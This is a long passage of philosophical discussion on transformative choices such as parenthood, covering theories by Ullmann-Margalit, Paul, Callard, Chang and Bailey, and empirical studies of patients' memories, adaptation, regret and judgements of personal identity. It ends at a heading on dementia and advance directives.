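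Ullmann-Margalit calls this opting, and contrasts it with converting and drifting. A convert's life also changes at the core, but she feels she has no alternative, and she comes to see her previous life as wrong or even wicked. A drifter makes a series of small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. Ullmann-Margalit cites research suggesting that many lawbreakers start this way, without ever deciding on a life of crime. Onlookers can easily confuse opting with converting. Tolstoy may seem to have opted when he went to live as a peasant, but Ullmann-Margalit suspects he was a convert.

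She then imagines someone who opts as carefully as possible. This person is well informed, has consistent beliefs and desires, and takes the option she believes will best satisfy those desires. Ullmann-Margalit grants that nobody could do better. But the person's beliefs and desires also form what Ullmann-Margalit calls a rationality base, the basis on which we assess whether someone's actions are rational. Opting replaces one base with another. The person cannot foresee the new base, for much the same reason Paul later gave for thinking that we cannot evaluate such changes in advance, and she has to choose using the old one. In the 2006 paper, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Ullmann-Margalit concluded that people make their most fundamental choices of standards "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons".

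The argument doesn't fully support this conclusion. A defender of the earlier standpoint can agree that the later self will judge by a different base but deny that this matters now, since nobody can choose from a base she doesn't have. To answer this, Ullmann-Margalit needs a further premise, that the best choice must also be defensible by the later base. The old base is also seldom replaced completely. She says herself that a person's general principles of rationality may stay the same, and a new mother normally keeps her honesty and her dislike of pain. If an option is clearly worse by the values a person will keep whatever she chooses, those values can rule it out.

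Ullmann-Margalit does not think that people who opt must be irrational. "Rational" can mean optimal, reasonable or merely not mad, and her argument concerns only the first. She tentatively suggests that a reasonable person will try to break a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry. An academic offered a post in a country she has never visited might teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family before deciding.

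The advice is sensible where people can follow it, but some choices, such as having a child, can't be tried for a term. Even when a step is reversible, reversing it may not restore a person's earlier values. After a year abroad, the academic can go home, but she may no longer want the life she left. She judges each step by values that the previous one may have altered, so she could arrive, by steps that each seemed reasonable, at a life she would have refused at the start. She differs from a drifter mainly in knowing that this could happen. The small steps do let her learn about the new life while leaving it is still fairly easy.

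### Picking

Shoppers face a much smaller version of the problem when they have no reason to prefer one option to another. Oxford University Press (2021), in a blog post on Ullmann-Margalit's work, gives the example of a shopper faced with several identical boxes of corn flakes. It would make no sense for her to deliberate, so she just takes one. In a 1977 paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this "picking" and reserved "choosing" for cases in which a person has a reason to prefer what she takes.

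Picking is defined by the balance of reasons, so it can occur even when the stakes are high. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought that picking extends to major decisions and perhaps to people's values, since justifying one's values by appealing to those same values would be circular.

Most big decisions, however, are not tied in the way the boxes are. If one box has a coin taped to it, the shopper has a reason to take that one. But if the young musician cannot decide between the piano and physics, a slightly higher salary for physicists is unlikely to settle the matter. Any small bonus would settle it if the two careers were exactly equal in value, so her difficulty is that she can't compare them precisely. She may still have to pick in the end, but she has plenty to deliberate about first.

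### Choosing in order to find out

Paul keeps standard decision theory and changes what the person is deciding about. The woman cannot know what being a parent would be like, but she can know whether she wants to find out and to discover who she would become. If she does, she can rationally have a child for the sake of this discovery, which Paul calls revelation, and if she would rather not find out, she can rationally decline. *Transformative Experience* treats the discovery as valuable in itself, whether the new life turns out good or bad.

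*Choosing to be changed*, a paper on Paul's proposal, applies it to Julia, a doctor who has always worked in a small English town and is deciding whether to volunteer in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She cannot tell what the work would be like for her or how it would change her. But she knows how much she values new experiences and learning how they affect her, and on Paul's view she can decide rationally on that basis.

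In his 2015 review of Paul's book, Bykvist objects that many normal people, himself included, do not care about discoveries of this kind, and he doubts that this makes them irrational. These people could use Paul's method only to say no or to say that they have no preference.

Revelation is also little help to someone choosing between two transformations. The musician will discover a new life and a new self whether she becomes a pianist or a physicist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Callard points out that if people value revelation for its own sake, they have no way to value one revelation more than another. Paul might answer that the musician can be more curious about one of the two lives. But if she is curious because of what she expects that life to contain, she is relying on the sort of forecast Paul wanted her to do without.

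The proposal seems worst as advice when other people are involved. A husband who asks his wife why she married him will not be satisfied to hear that she wanted to see what it was like, and a child who asks why his parents had him deserves a better answer too. Paul could reply that this is a moral objection, and that it would apply equally to someone who had a child purely out of self-interest. That reply may save her claim about rationality. She also accepts that people can act on other kinds of reasons, so she need not say that curiosity is the only good reason to have a child. Even so, prospective parents deciding what they should do would need to look beyond revelation for most of their reasons.

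*Choosing to be changed* suggests that people facing such a choice look to their practical identity, meaning the values, roles and commitments they endorse as their own. Julia has a reason to go to Syria because she is a doctor who cares about people in need, whatever the work turns out to feel like. The paper would use revelation only to break a tie, when a person's commitments support both options equally. Relying on practical identity is in effect a return to the standpoint before the change, and the paper defends it by asking why Julia should worry now about changes in her values that she can neither predict nor control.

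Paul's own proposal also relies on the earlier standpoint, since the desire to discover a new self is one of the person's present preferences. She may lose it along with the others. Curiosity alone cannot distinguish good transformations from bad ones. Gandhi would discover a new self if he took the murder pill, so he has to appeal to his other present values to refuse it.

### Working towards a value

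In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard rejects the idea that people usually change their values by making one decision and then waiting for its effects. The Philosophers' Magazine's review of the book describes her example of a student who takes a music appreciation class and has to work to stay awake. The student does not yet enjoy the music much, but she believes there is something in it to enjoy, and she is trying to become a person who can hear it.

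Neither standpoint fully explains what this student is doing. The class is dull by her current tastes, and she does not yet have the values that would make it rewarding. Callard says she acts on a proleptic reason, a provisional reason that aims at a good she knows she does not yet fully appreciate. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that we cannot derive such a reason from the student's current desires, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying values she already has.

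The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* objects that Callard's aspirants have no real desire for what they pursue, only an intellectual respect for it. If the student does have some desire for music, that desire could perhaps explain her behaviour, just as Giang's wish to be more frivolous explained why he sought Gail's company. Callard could answer that a slight liking for music would explain why the student goes to class, but not why she blames herself rather than the music when she is bored.

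The account fits gradual changes best. Callard thinks that parenthood is more gradual than Paul suggests. Thomason explains in a review of *Aspiration* that people who become parents have usually spent time imagining it, reading about it and watching how children behave. Deciding to go ahead is only one stage of a longer process. This describes many planned pregnancies well, but it does not describe an unplanned pregnancy, Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, or a vampire's bite, which leaves no time for practice. Someone whose life changes suddenly may begin to aspire afterwards, as when a man who unexpectedly becomes a father works at becoming a good one, but by then he is no longer deciding whether to change.

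Callard's terms also seem to favour the later standpoint. Saying that the student has a partial grasp of the value of music implies that the value is there and that she will see it better later. But a cult recruit could describe himself the same way. He knows that his devotion is weak, he trusts that there is something he does not yet understand, and he works hard to improve. If he succeeds, he will say that he now understands it. We cannot tell whether he is aspiring to a value or talking himself into an error unless we already know whether the cult's teaching is worth anything.

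Callard does let other people assess an aspirant's progress. DemystifySci's *become your future self* quotes her as saying that people with the relevant expertise can tell an aspirant to try harder or to give up. A music teacher may well advise a student to stop, so approval is not automatic. But the experts are judging whether she can reach the goal, and they generally became experts by coming to share the values she is trying to acquire. The same rule would make vampires the best judges of someone who wants to become a vampire. The student might instead use a check that does not depend on experts, and ask whether her new taste explains what she used to miss. Some philosophers ask the same of a new scientific theory.

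### Making a commitment

Chang (2015) argues in *Transformative Choices* that philosophers have concentrated on the wrong kind of transformation. In most of their examples, an event that follows the choice changes the person. Mike May, for instance, had an operation that partially restored his sight after 43 years of blindness, and living as a sighted person then changed him. Chang believes ordinary theories of rational choice can handle such cases, because people can usually put at least a rough value on the outcome. She is more interested in cases where making the choice itself changes the chooser. Her examples include a Hollywood plastic surgeon who decides to give up her wealth and volunteer as a doctor in a war zone.

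Chang holds that a person can give herself a reason to take an option by committing herself to it. Nearly all theories of rational choice assume that a person cannot create a reason just by choosing. For Chang, commitment has this role when the person's other reasons leave open what she should do. Suppose a woman has good reasons to have a child and good reasons not to, and neither set outweighs the other. By committing herself to motherhood, she adds a reason to have a child and so makes herself someone for whom having one is the rational choice.

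The standard worry about reasons made by the will is that people could use them to justify anything. The philosopher Jerry Cohen raised this objection to Christine Korsgaard, who traces reasons to the will. He imagined a Mafioso who decides to shoot his enemies in the kneecaps and so acquires a reason to do it. Chang answers that people can create reasons only when the reasons they already have don't settle the choice. The Mafioso already has decisive reasons not to shoot anyone, so his commitment cannot make the shooting right.

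These limits deal with Cohen's example, but a milder version of the worry remains. The undecided woman could have committed herself to staying childless, and that commitment would have supported itself equally well. If nothing favoured either commitment beforehand, making one looks a lot like picking. Afterwards, though, the shopper could swap her corn flakes for another box without a second thought, whereas the woman has a reason to persist when motherhood becomes hard.

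Chang's account also doesn't settle the case of Paul's child-free woman, whose present reasons clearly favour the life she has. Her reasons are evenly balanced only if she also counts those she would have as a mother, and the defenders of the two standpoints disagree about whether she should.

### Whether anything was lost

In Ullmann-Margalit's description, opting involves a sense of loss, because the person lives with the shadow of the option she rejected. The convert has no such regret, since she thinks her old life was wrong. But a story in a footnote to *Big Decisions* suggests that the shadow can fade even after a deliberate choice. A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as he thought his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring in just the way he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is to say whether he opted rightly,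 and on whose behalf, but does not answer. If neither his old values nor his new ones have authority over the choice, it is hard to see how either could establish that losing his old liveliness was a real loss.

Picking gives a clear answer only in the simplest cases. A shopper who picks one of several identical boxes of corn flakes loses nothing by leaving the others. But a physicist who could have been a pianist has missed something that physics does not offer, even if she had no better reason to choose the piano.

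On Paul's proposal, a person who chooses revelation gets what she chose as soon as she finds out what her new life is like, even if she has lost a great deal. The discovery is valuable to her however the life turns out, so making it is no evidence that her new life is better or worse than the one she gave up.

Callard's music student will probably think she lost little when she stopped being bored by symphonies, since she now sees her boredom as a failure to hear them properly. It is harder to say that Alcibiades, another of Callard's examples, would have lost little by giving up politics for philosophy. Plato portrays him as torn between a political career and the wisdom that Socrates offers. Choosing philosophy would have given him a better grasp of wisdom, but this would not show that the career had been worthless.

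Chang's account allows most for loss, because a commitment adds a reason for one option without removing the reasons for the other. The plastic surgeon can be right to leave and still have given up comforts worth having. Chang's hardest example is the heroine of William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, whom the Nazis force to choose which of her two children to save. She saves her son, and her part in her daughter's death haunts her. Even if her choice gave her a new reason to save him, she had as much reason as before to save her daughter.

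## Whether the later self can tell what was lost

A mother who says she gave up little by having a child is comparing her present life with one she remembers. Her opinion deserves special weight only if she can still tell what the earlier life was worth to her. The philosopher Olivia Bailey argues that people in the mother's position often cannot, because a change that gives someone new values can also damage their access to the old ones.

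### Two kinds of loss

Bailey starts from a person's sensibility, the settled pattern of emotional response that makes things appear good, bad, dull or moving. To feel an emotion toward something is to see it as deserving that emotion. Someone who feels awe at a giant sequoia sees the tree as awesome because it is massive, ancient and scarred by fire. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas once wrote that he despises trees. A person with his tastes might accept that his friends are right about the sequoia, and might be good at predicting who will admire it, but he could not see for himself why it deserves awe.

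Sensibilities also change within a single life. As a child, Bailey loved rococo art, with its gilding and frills, and now she loves only symmetry and plain forms. She says her sense of beauty has been "re-keyed", meaning it now responds to different features. Other people add a new sensibility and keep the old one. For example, someone who moves between two social circles may enjoy slapstick in one and dry wit in the other.

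Re-keying threatens a person's knowledge of what her old experiences were like. Paul had mostly treated this knowledge as secure, so that a vampire who became human again would know what to expect from a second bite. Bailey responds by citing research suggesting that people reconstruct past experiences much as they imagine future ones, filling the gaps with their present attitudes. The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues found that the more people had changed their opinion of something, the less accurately they remembered their earlier feelings about it. People rarely misremembered whether a feeling had been good or bad, but they misjudged how strong it had been.

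A mother may remember correctly that she enjoyed her free weekends but underestimate how much. Pettigrew's method for putting two selves' values on one scale would then give the wrong result, because it relies on her memory of how much better she used to think one life was than another. Bailey does not claim that such memories always fail. People could hardly feel nostalgic for the songs they loved as teenagers if they had no idea what loving them had been like.

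A person can also stop understanding why an old response made sense, even if she remembers it perfectly. Bailey may recall exactly how much Fragonard's painting *The Swing* used to delight her. To understand that delight from the inside, she would have to picture the painting as beautiful because it is frilly. But she now immediately finds the frilliness awful, and she cannot see it as awful and wonderful at the same time. Suppressing her dislike would not be enough, since she may no longer have the taste that made frills attractive.

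These two losses can occur separately. Bailey could remember her delight and find it baffling. A mother might see why a free weekend is worth having but wrongly remember her own as rather empty. A diary could correct the mother's mistake, but Bailey could read her own childhood praise for *The Swing* and still not see what she had seen in it.

A person who is baffled by her old response to a painting may have learned that the response was a mistake, in which case her bafflement is no misfortune. But she might instead believe that the painting really is wonderful and that she has lost touch with something of value by becoming too dull to appreciate it. Someone who thinks that things are beautiful only in relation to her current responses will never see a change this way, because on her view the beauty disappears along with the response.

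Bailey's own conclusion is that Paul's ideal of authentic choice is hard to meet even when someone chooses to return to a way of life she already knows. Her argument also raises a problem for Mill's competent judges. A judge who has lived both ways may have forgotten how good one life was, or may remember finding it good but no longer understand why. She cannot tell from her bafflement whether she has seen through an illusion or stopped noticing something good. Bailey explains how such a judge can fail, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

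### People who have lived both ways

Some of the best evidence comes from patients who have had a colostomy, an operation that brings the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where a bag collects the waste. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it. *Misremembering colostomies* (2006) surveyed 195 patients by mail, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public recruited online. It measured how people valued life with a colostomy using a time trade-off, which asks how much life someone would give up to be free of a condition. A person who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight in full health gives it a utility of 0.8.

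Former patients, like the public, gave life with a colostomy a much lower utility than current patients did. Both groups of patients had lived with and without a colostomy, so both seem to have the experience Mill asked for, yet they disagreed. The researchers suggest that former patients may have relied on a theory of how a colostomy affects people instead of remembering their own lives accurately.

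However, the survey did not record what the former patients had thought while they had colostomies, and they may really have been less happy. In a separate study, researchers contacted 107 patients who had just had a colostomy or a similar operation, and surveyed those who agreed over the next six months. Life satisfaction rose among patients whose operation was permanent but not among those whose operation was temporary, perhaps because people who expect a condition to end do less to adapt to it. If the former patients had spent their time waiting for the reversal, their low ratings could be accurate memories of a bad period.

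Boyd (1990) compared two groups of people treated for rectal cancer. One group had surgery that left them with colostomies, and the other had radiotherapy and no colostomy. The surgery group rated life with a colostomy more highly, so having had cancer does not by itself explain why people with colostomies give high ratings. Living with a colostomy seems to matter, though the comparison does not show whether it teaches people something or changes their standards.

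*Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients* addresses whether health economists should use current or cured patients' ratings of a condition. Cured patients give lower ratings, so using theirs makes a cure appear more beneficial. Current patients know what the condition is like after adapting to it, which is how most people with a long-term condition will spend most of their time. Cured patients can compare the condition with recovery, but only from memory.

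### What a high rating can mean

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair rates her life at 8 out of 10. Her life may be going well. Or she may have changed what she means by an 8, so that she now gives it to a life she would once have called a 6. She may also have forgotten how good her life was before she used a wheelchair, and so have nothing better to compare it with.

Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what a rating means. The trial protocol *Prospective, multicenter, controlled study of quality of life, psychological adjustment process* describes it as a change in patients' standards, their values or their idea of what a questionnaire measures. A patient might start comparing herself with other patients instead of with healthy people, or decide that "quality of life" has more to do with friendship than with walking.

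Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) suggest in *It must be awful for them* that patients and healthy people may rate a condition differently without either group being wrong about it. People tend to notice differences near their own situation more than distant ones. To a healthy person, mild and severe lung disease may both look terrible, while someone with moderate lung disease may see a large difference between them.

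*Do retrospective and prospective quality of life assessments differ*, by Adang, Kootstra and colleagues, includes the earlier measurements that the colostomy survey lacked. Its 22 patients had diabetes and kidney failure and received a new pancreas and kidney. They rated their quality of life from 0 to 10 before the operation and three times after it. On the later occasions, they also rated their life before the operation from memory.

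| Time of the interview | Quality of life now | Quality of life before the transplant, from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Before the transplant | 5.23 | |
| 5 months after | 7.05 | 3.27 |
| 12 months after | 7.62 | 3.14 |
| 18 months after | 7.40 | 3.05 |

Five months after the transplant, patients rated their lives 1.82 points higher than they had before it, but 3.78 points higher than they now rated that earlier period in retrospect. Adang and colleagues think response shift explains the difference better than poor memory does. On this account, patients had lowered the standard by which they judged their lives while they were ill, and judged the same period by a higher standard after the transplant. Hope for the future does not seem to explain the difference, since 59 per cent of patients had expected their health to improve when asked before the operation, and 64 per cent did five months after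 it.

The argument that poor memory does not explain the shift is less convincing. Adang and colleagues point out that the shift was systematic, but patients who feel much better may all wrongly infer that they must have felt terrible before. Adang and colleagues also cite a study in which patients whose transplants had failed tended to remember life before the operation as better than it had been. People may therefore exaggerate the contrast between their present and their past, whether their lives have improved or worsened. If parents do the same, a contented mother will remember her childless years as emptier than they were, and an unhappy one will remember them as happier than they were.

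Researchers can isolate errors of memory by studying people who have returned to their earlier state. The injury study *Retrospective evaluation versus population norms for the measurement of baseline health status* used a scale on which 1 is full health. Among 287 people who had fully recovered after five months, average health was 0.95, and they recalled their health before the injury as 0.98. The two figures should have matched if their memories were unbiased, so they remembered their earlier health a little too favourably. Among the 961 who had not recovered, the gap was 0.23, far more than a memory error of 0.03 could explain. But the questionnaire behind this scale asks about concrete matters such as pain and mobility, and people may remember those much better than they remember what they valued.

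Another approach avoids long-term memory by asking people how they feel at many moments in their ordinary lives. *Ignorance of hedonic adaptation to hemodialysis* used this method with kidney patients on dialysis and with healthy people. It found no evidence that the patients were less happy, and healthy people did not anticipate this when they tried to forecast life on dialysis. When the participants later estimated and recalled their own moods, the patients were quite accurate, while the healthy people remembered their moods as worse than they had been.

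The result is good evidence that many patients' daily lives feel all right, because patients could report their mood without remembering life before dialysis. But it does not rule out a loss. A person can be cheerful all day and still regret that she had to give up her work. Patients might also have come to use the mood scale differently. Researchers can check for this by asking patients and healthy people to rate the same short descriptions of other people's lives. If patients rate every description higher, they are probably using the numbers differently, although they may instead disagree about how bad some of those lives are.

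A thorough study would follow the same people through a change, sampling their moods, having them rate the same descriptions each time, and later comparing their memories with what they said at the time. This could help researchers tell whether people's ratings of their lives reflect how good those lives are, a change in how they use the scale, or a faded memory. If a woman's values had changed as well, she might use the scale consistently, remember everything and still rate her old life lower than she once did. Researchers could then detect that she had changed her mind, but not whether the change was an improvement.

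### Regret

Researchers and pollsters have asked parents directly for the judgement that the child-free woman wants to predict. In 2021 the psychologist Konrad Piotrowski estimated from two national samples in Poland that about 11 to 14 per cent of parents regretted having children. In a YouGov poll in Britain the same year, 8 per cent of parents said they currently regretted it, and another 6 per cent said they had once regretted it but no longer did.

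The true figures could be higher, because many people think it shameful for a parent to admit regret. Even a low figure would not show that the other parents chose well, because love for a child can, as Harman argued, make a parent reasonably glad of a worse choice. Regret may therefore be more informative than gladness, since parents who report it usually do so despite loving their children. It is harder to draw conclusions from the parents who stopped regretting their choice, because their lives may have become easier as the children grew, or they may have got used to something they could not undo.

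A surgical study suggests that regret can follow real differences in outcomes. *Long-Term Followup of Patients with Active J-Reservoirs after Restorative Proctocolectomy* describes patients who had lived with an ileostomy, an opening from the small bowel, before surgeons built them an internal reservoir. Of these patients, 86 per cent said that life with the reservoir was better. Three per cent often regretted the operation and another 10 per cent sometimes did. The patients with regrets had to empty their bowels more often at night and had poorer scores on a general health questionnaire. We would not expect this pattern if people simply came to approve of whatever had happened to them. However, the patients' comparison with the ileostomy depends on memory, and they may have remembered it as harshly as the former colostomy patients remembered theirs.

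### Disabled people's testimony

In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent described their quality of life as good or excellent, although outsiders tend to assume that such lives are bad. Albrecht and Devlieger called this contrast the disability paradox. Many of those who rated their lives well attributed this to a sense of balance in themselves and in their relationships. Nearly half gave a less favourable answer, so the interviews do not show that serious disability makes no difference. According to Bioethics Today's *A Disability Perspective on Advance Directives*, studies have repeatedly found that disabled people rate their lives nearly as highly as other people do, and much more highly than non-disabled people expect.

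The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that sceptics beg the question if they treat disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference, like that of Elster's fox. They have to assume that disabled people have settled for something worse, which is what these people's testimony gives us reason to doubt. Barnes defends the view that being disabled is one way of being different and does not by itself make a person worse off. She draws a comparison with gay people who are glad to be gay in a society that makes their lives harder. Few people would now explain away their gladness as a way of coping.

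Her reply works against a sceptic whose only evidence of adaptation is that someone is both disabled and content. It is weaker when there is independent evidence, such as the transplant patients' revised view of their lives during illness. But anyone who discounts testimony for this reason should examine healthy people's testimony in the same way, and in the dialysis study it was the healthy participants who misremembered their moods.

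It also matters when the disability began. A woman who has been deaf from birth does not rely on memories of hearing when she says her life is good, so forgetting cannot explain her answer. But she also cannot compare her life with a hearing one from experience. Someone who became deaf at thirty can make that comparison, but she may misremember what her life was like when she could hear.

Not all adaptation is alike. *Adaptation and illness severity* defines it as a change in the person while her circumstances stay the same, which leaves open whether she has learned something or lowered her hopes. Menzel, Dolan and colleagues, in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, note that illness leads some people to what they regard as a more insightful idea of health, while others limit their happiness to what they think they can achieve. *Whom should we ask*,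 a systematic review of such arguments, describes a patient with multiple sclerosis who has learned not to mind minor frustrations that once upset her. She seems to have gained an ability that would be worth having even if she were cured, whereas someone who has stopped wanting whatever she cannot achieve is closer to the fox.

### Ignorance before the change

The earlier self has never lived the new life, so defenders of her standpoint face a similar charge if they object that the later self has forgotten the old one. In a lecture to health economists, the psychologist Kahneman (2008) argued that when researchers ask sighted members of the public to choose between blindness and perfect health, the answers measure their fear of blindness. People judging an illness they have not had also tend to concentrate on what it would take away and overlook the parts of life it would leave unchanged.

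The review *Misimagining the unimaginable* concludes that patients misreport their well-being and that healthy people mispredict how illness would affect them emotionally. Halpern and Arnold (2008), in *Affective Forecasting*, warned that patients making serious medical decisions may misjudge how they would adjust to disability. They had to rely mainly on psychological research from outside medicine because nobody had yet directly studied how accurately patients predict their own future well-being.

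People also seem to underestimate how much they will change. In 2013 Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a set of studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, the first group reported more change than the second group predicted. In a related study, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week.

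Most of these comparisons were between different people, such as thirty-year-olds looking ahead and forty-year-olds looking back, so the gap could be partly due to the older group exaggerating how much they had changed. Quoidbach and his colleagues compared their personality results with a study that had tested the same people twice, and concluded that poor prediction was at least partly responsible. The finding gives the child-free woman a reason to doubt that her values are as fixed as they feel, but no reason to expect them to change in a particular direction.

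A mistaken forecast can be harmful when people act on it and cannot reverse the result. Bioethics Today gives the example of advance directives, in which healthy people refuse treatment in case they become severely impaired. Some of them would have come to accept the condition they thought intolerable if they had lived long enough to adapt. A later self's mistakes about the past are sometimes easier to correct. Before having a child, a woman could keep a diary of how she spends her weekends and how much she enjoys them, and later check her memories against it. When she is deciding whether to have a child, she has no such record of motherhood, only the reports of other women. Even with the diary, she might not understand as a mother why those weekends had meant so much to her.

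## Whether the earlier and later selves are one person

Some philosophers doubt the child-free woman's assumption that she and the mother who is glad of her child would be the same person. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that changes to a person's core beliefs and desires make her a "different person", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that others describe the change as a replacement. If they mean this literally, the mother's happiness benefits the woman who is deciding no more than a stranger's would. But then the woman's present wishes have no special claim on the mother either, as Beck objected in the case of Parfit's Russian.

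Anyone who argues that the later self is a different person has to accept both results. If the woman decides against having a child because the contented mother would be someone else, she can't also insist that the mother, if she comes to exist, must keep to the woman's plans. The woman could still care about the mother's happiness, as she cares about her friends', but not out of self-interest.

### Connection by degrees

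Parfit denied that the question always needs a yes-or-no answer. In *Reasons and Persons*, he described the psychological connections between a person at different times, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief or desire. Two selves can have many of these connections or few. Parfit called the connectedness strong when the number of connections is at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person.

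Strong connections can also form a chain. Suppose a woman is strongly connected to herself from each day to the next between the ages of 20 and 80. At 80 she is psychologically continuous with her 20-year-old self, even if her direct connection to that self is very weak because she remembers nothing of being 20 and shares none of the ambitions she had then.

Parfit thought that these relations matter more than identity itself, and that a person can rationally care less about a future self with whom she will have little connection. But he didn't think this entitles her to treat that self badly. He imagines a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. If the boy regards the older man almost as another person, Parfit says, he should recognise that harming the man is wrong in the same way as harming other people.

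On this view, becoming a mother would usually weaken the woman's connection to her earlier self without breaking it, since she would keep most of her memories and many of her tastes. Her future happiness would still partly benefit her, and her earlier wishes might keep some of their force. But knowing that the connection is a matter of degree is little help to someone who must either follow an earlier wish or disregard it, as the wife of Parfit's young Russian must.

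According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chan (2019) argues in *Transformed By Faith* that a person can remain the same being through a transformation while her practical identity changes. Chan uses this term for the features that make up the self a person cares about when she pursues her own interests, including her core preferences, her life goals and her sense of who she is from the inside.

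Chan applies the distinction to Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God because a believer stands to gain infinite happiness. She argues that faith would give the unbeliever a new practical identity, so the happiness would not benefit the person now deciding. She concludes that the Wager's appeal to self-interest fails.

Chan's argument may lead to implausible conclusions. A severely depressed woman might expect treatment to change her goals and whole outlook, yet it would be strange to tell her that recovery is not in her interest. Chan could answer that the illness has suppressed goals the woman still has, but this will not be true of everyone who recovers.

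In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Bernard Williams described a case that also counts against her view. Someone learns that he will be tortured tomorrow, and that a surgeon will first replace his memories and character. Learning about the surgery doesn't seem to make the torture any less frightening. People apparently fear pain for the being who will feel it, whatever that being then values. It is easier to doubt that he would benefit if projects he now finds worthless succeeded. Being the same being may therefore be enough for some interests but not others.

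### What people count as the same person

Chan's account groups preferences, goals and outlook together, but most people seem to think some traits matter far more than others. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online studies with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Depending on the version, he comes out of surgery unchanged or missing one mental faculty. Participants rated the statement that he was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement).

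The average was 2.3 when Jim was unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or the memories of his own life, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Only the last average was above the neutral midpoint of 4.

In another study, 209 people considered pills that would each remove a single trait, and rated how much the person would change on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Moral traits averaged 61 per cent, personality traits 52, desires and preferences 40, and memories 39. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53 per cent, compared with 22 for memories of commuting. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memory matters to people largely because of its links to their moral and social lives.

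Wanting to be a doctor scored only 36 per cent, although philosophers might well count this ambition among a person's core preferences. This may be because the participants were judging a stranger, to whom medicine might not have meant much. Molouki, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that people also see a change as drastic if it affects something that shapes much of the rest of a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a philosopher whose work affects how she approaches everything, and who would see losing it as drastic.

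Molouki and colleagues also found that bad or unwanted changes seem more drastic than good or welcome ones, apparently because people expect their future selves to improve. A woman who dreads motherhood may therefore be more likely than a woman who longs for a child to feel that it would replace her, even if both would change by the same amount. If so, that feeling is partly a result of her reluctance and can't be a separate reason for it.

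These studies used imaginary cases, but Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 family members and friends, mostly spouses, of people with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages empathy and social restraint. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) mainly affects movement, so it served as a comparison. The table gives average answers to three of the questions.

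| | ALS | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the same person underneath (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Seems like a stranger (1 to 4) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| Effect on daily functioning (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

The diseases had similar effects on daily life, so their overall severity does not explain why the patients seemed to have changed by such different amounts. Strohminger and Nichols then fitted a statistical model to separate the effects of different symptoms. Moral change was by far the strongest predictor of perceived identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73, compared with 0.15 for language impairment. Memory loss, depression and changes in non-moral personality traits had no measurable effect once the model accounted for the other symptoms.

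The respondents were volunteers from online support groups, and the same person rated both the patient's moral traits and whether he still seemed himself. A wife whose marriage had suffered might rate him harshly on both. Even in frontotemporal dementia, the average rating for "same person underneath" was at the middle of the scale, so relatives did not generally report that someone else had taken the patient's place.

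The findings do help with one problem in Pettigrew's proposal. Weights based on shared psychology seem to favour the murderer Gandhi would become. Most people would probably say that Gandhi would change more by losing his objection to killing than by losing many of his memories. A measure of similarity that followed their judgements would give the murderer much less weight. But it would do so because people care about morality, and someone would still have to justify using their moral concerns to measure how alike two selves are.

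### The true self

People often defend a change by saying that it brought out who someone really was, or oppose it by saying that it buried their true self. To test how people make this judgement, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) told participants about someone unlike themselves whose behaviour had changed, and asked whether the new behaviour came from that person's true self. Participants were more likely to think so when the person had become morally better than when the person had become morally worse.

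In a second study, liberals and conservatives were each more inclined than the other group to see the true self in a change towards their own side's values. The evidence for this was thin, since this political effect accounted for only about 4 per cent of the relevant variation in the ratings. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans. The preference for morally good changes was smaller than before, falling from 39 per cent of the variation to 20 per cent on one measure, but the political effect rose to 35 per cent.

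This weakens appeals to a true self from either standpoint. The child-free woman may say that motherhood would suppress her true self, and her sister may say that it would bring it out. If each finds the true self in the life she approves of, neither has given the other a reason to change her mind. The same applies to calling the Russian landowner's youthful socialism his real self.

The experiments do not prove that there is no true self, though Buddhists who deny any lasting self would agree, for other reasons, that there is none. A defender of the true self could try to define it without relying on approval, perhaps as the values a person has held longest. But a lifelong bigot's true self would then be bigoted, which few people who appeal to true selves would want to accept.

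### Dementia and advance directives

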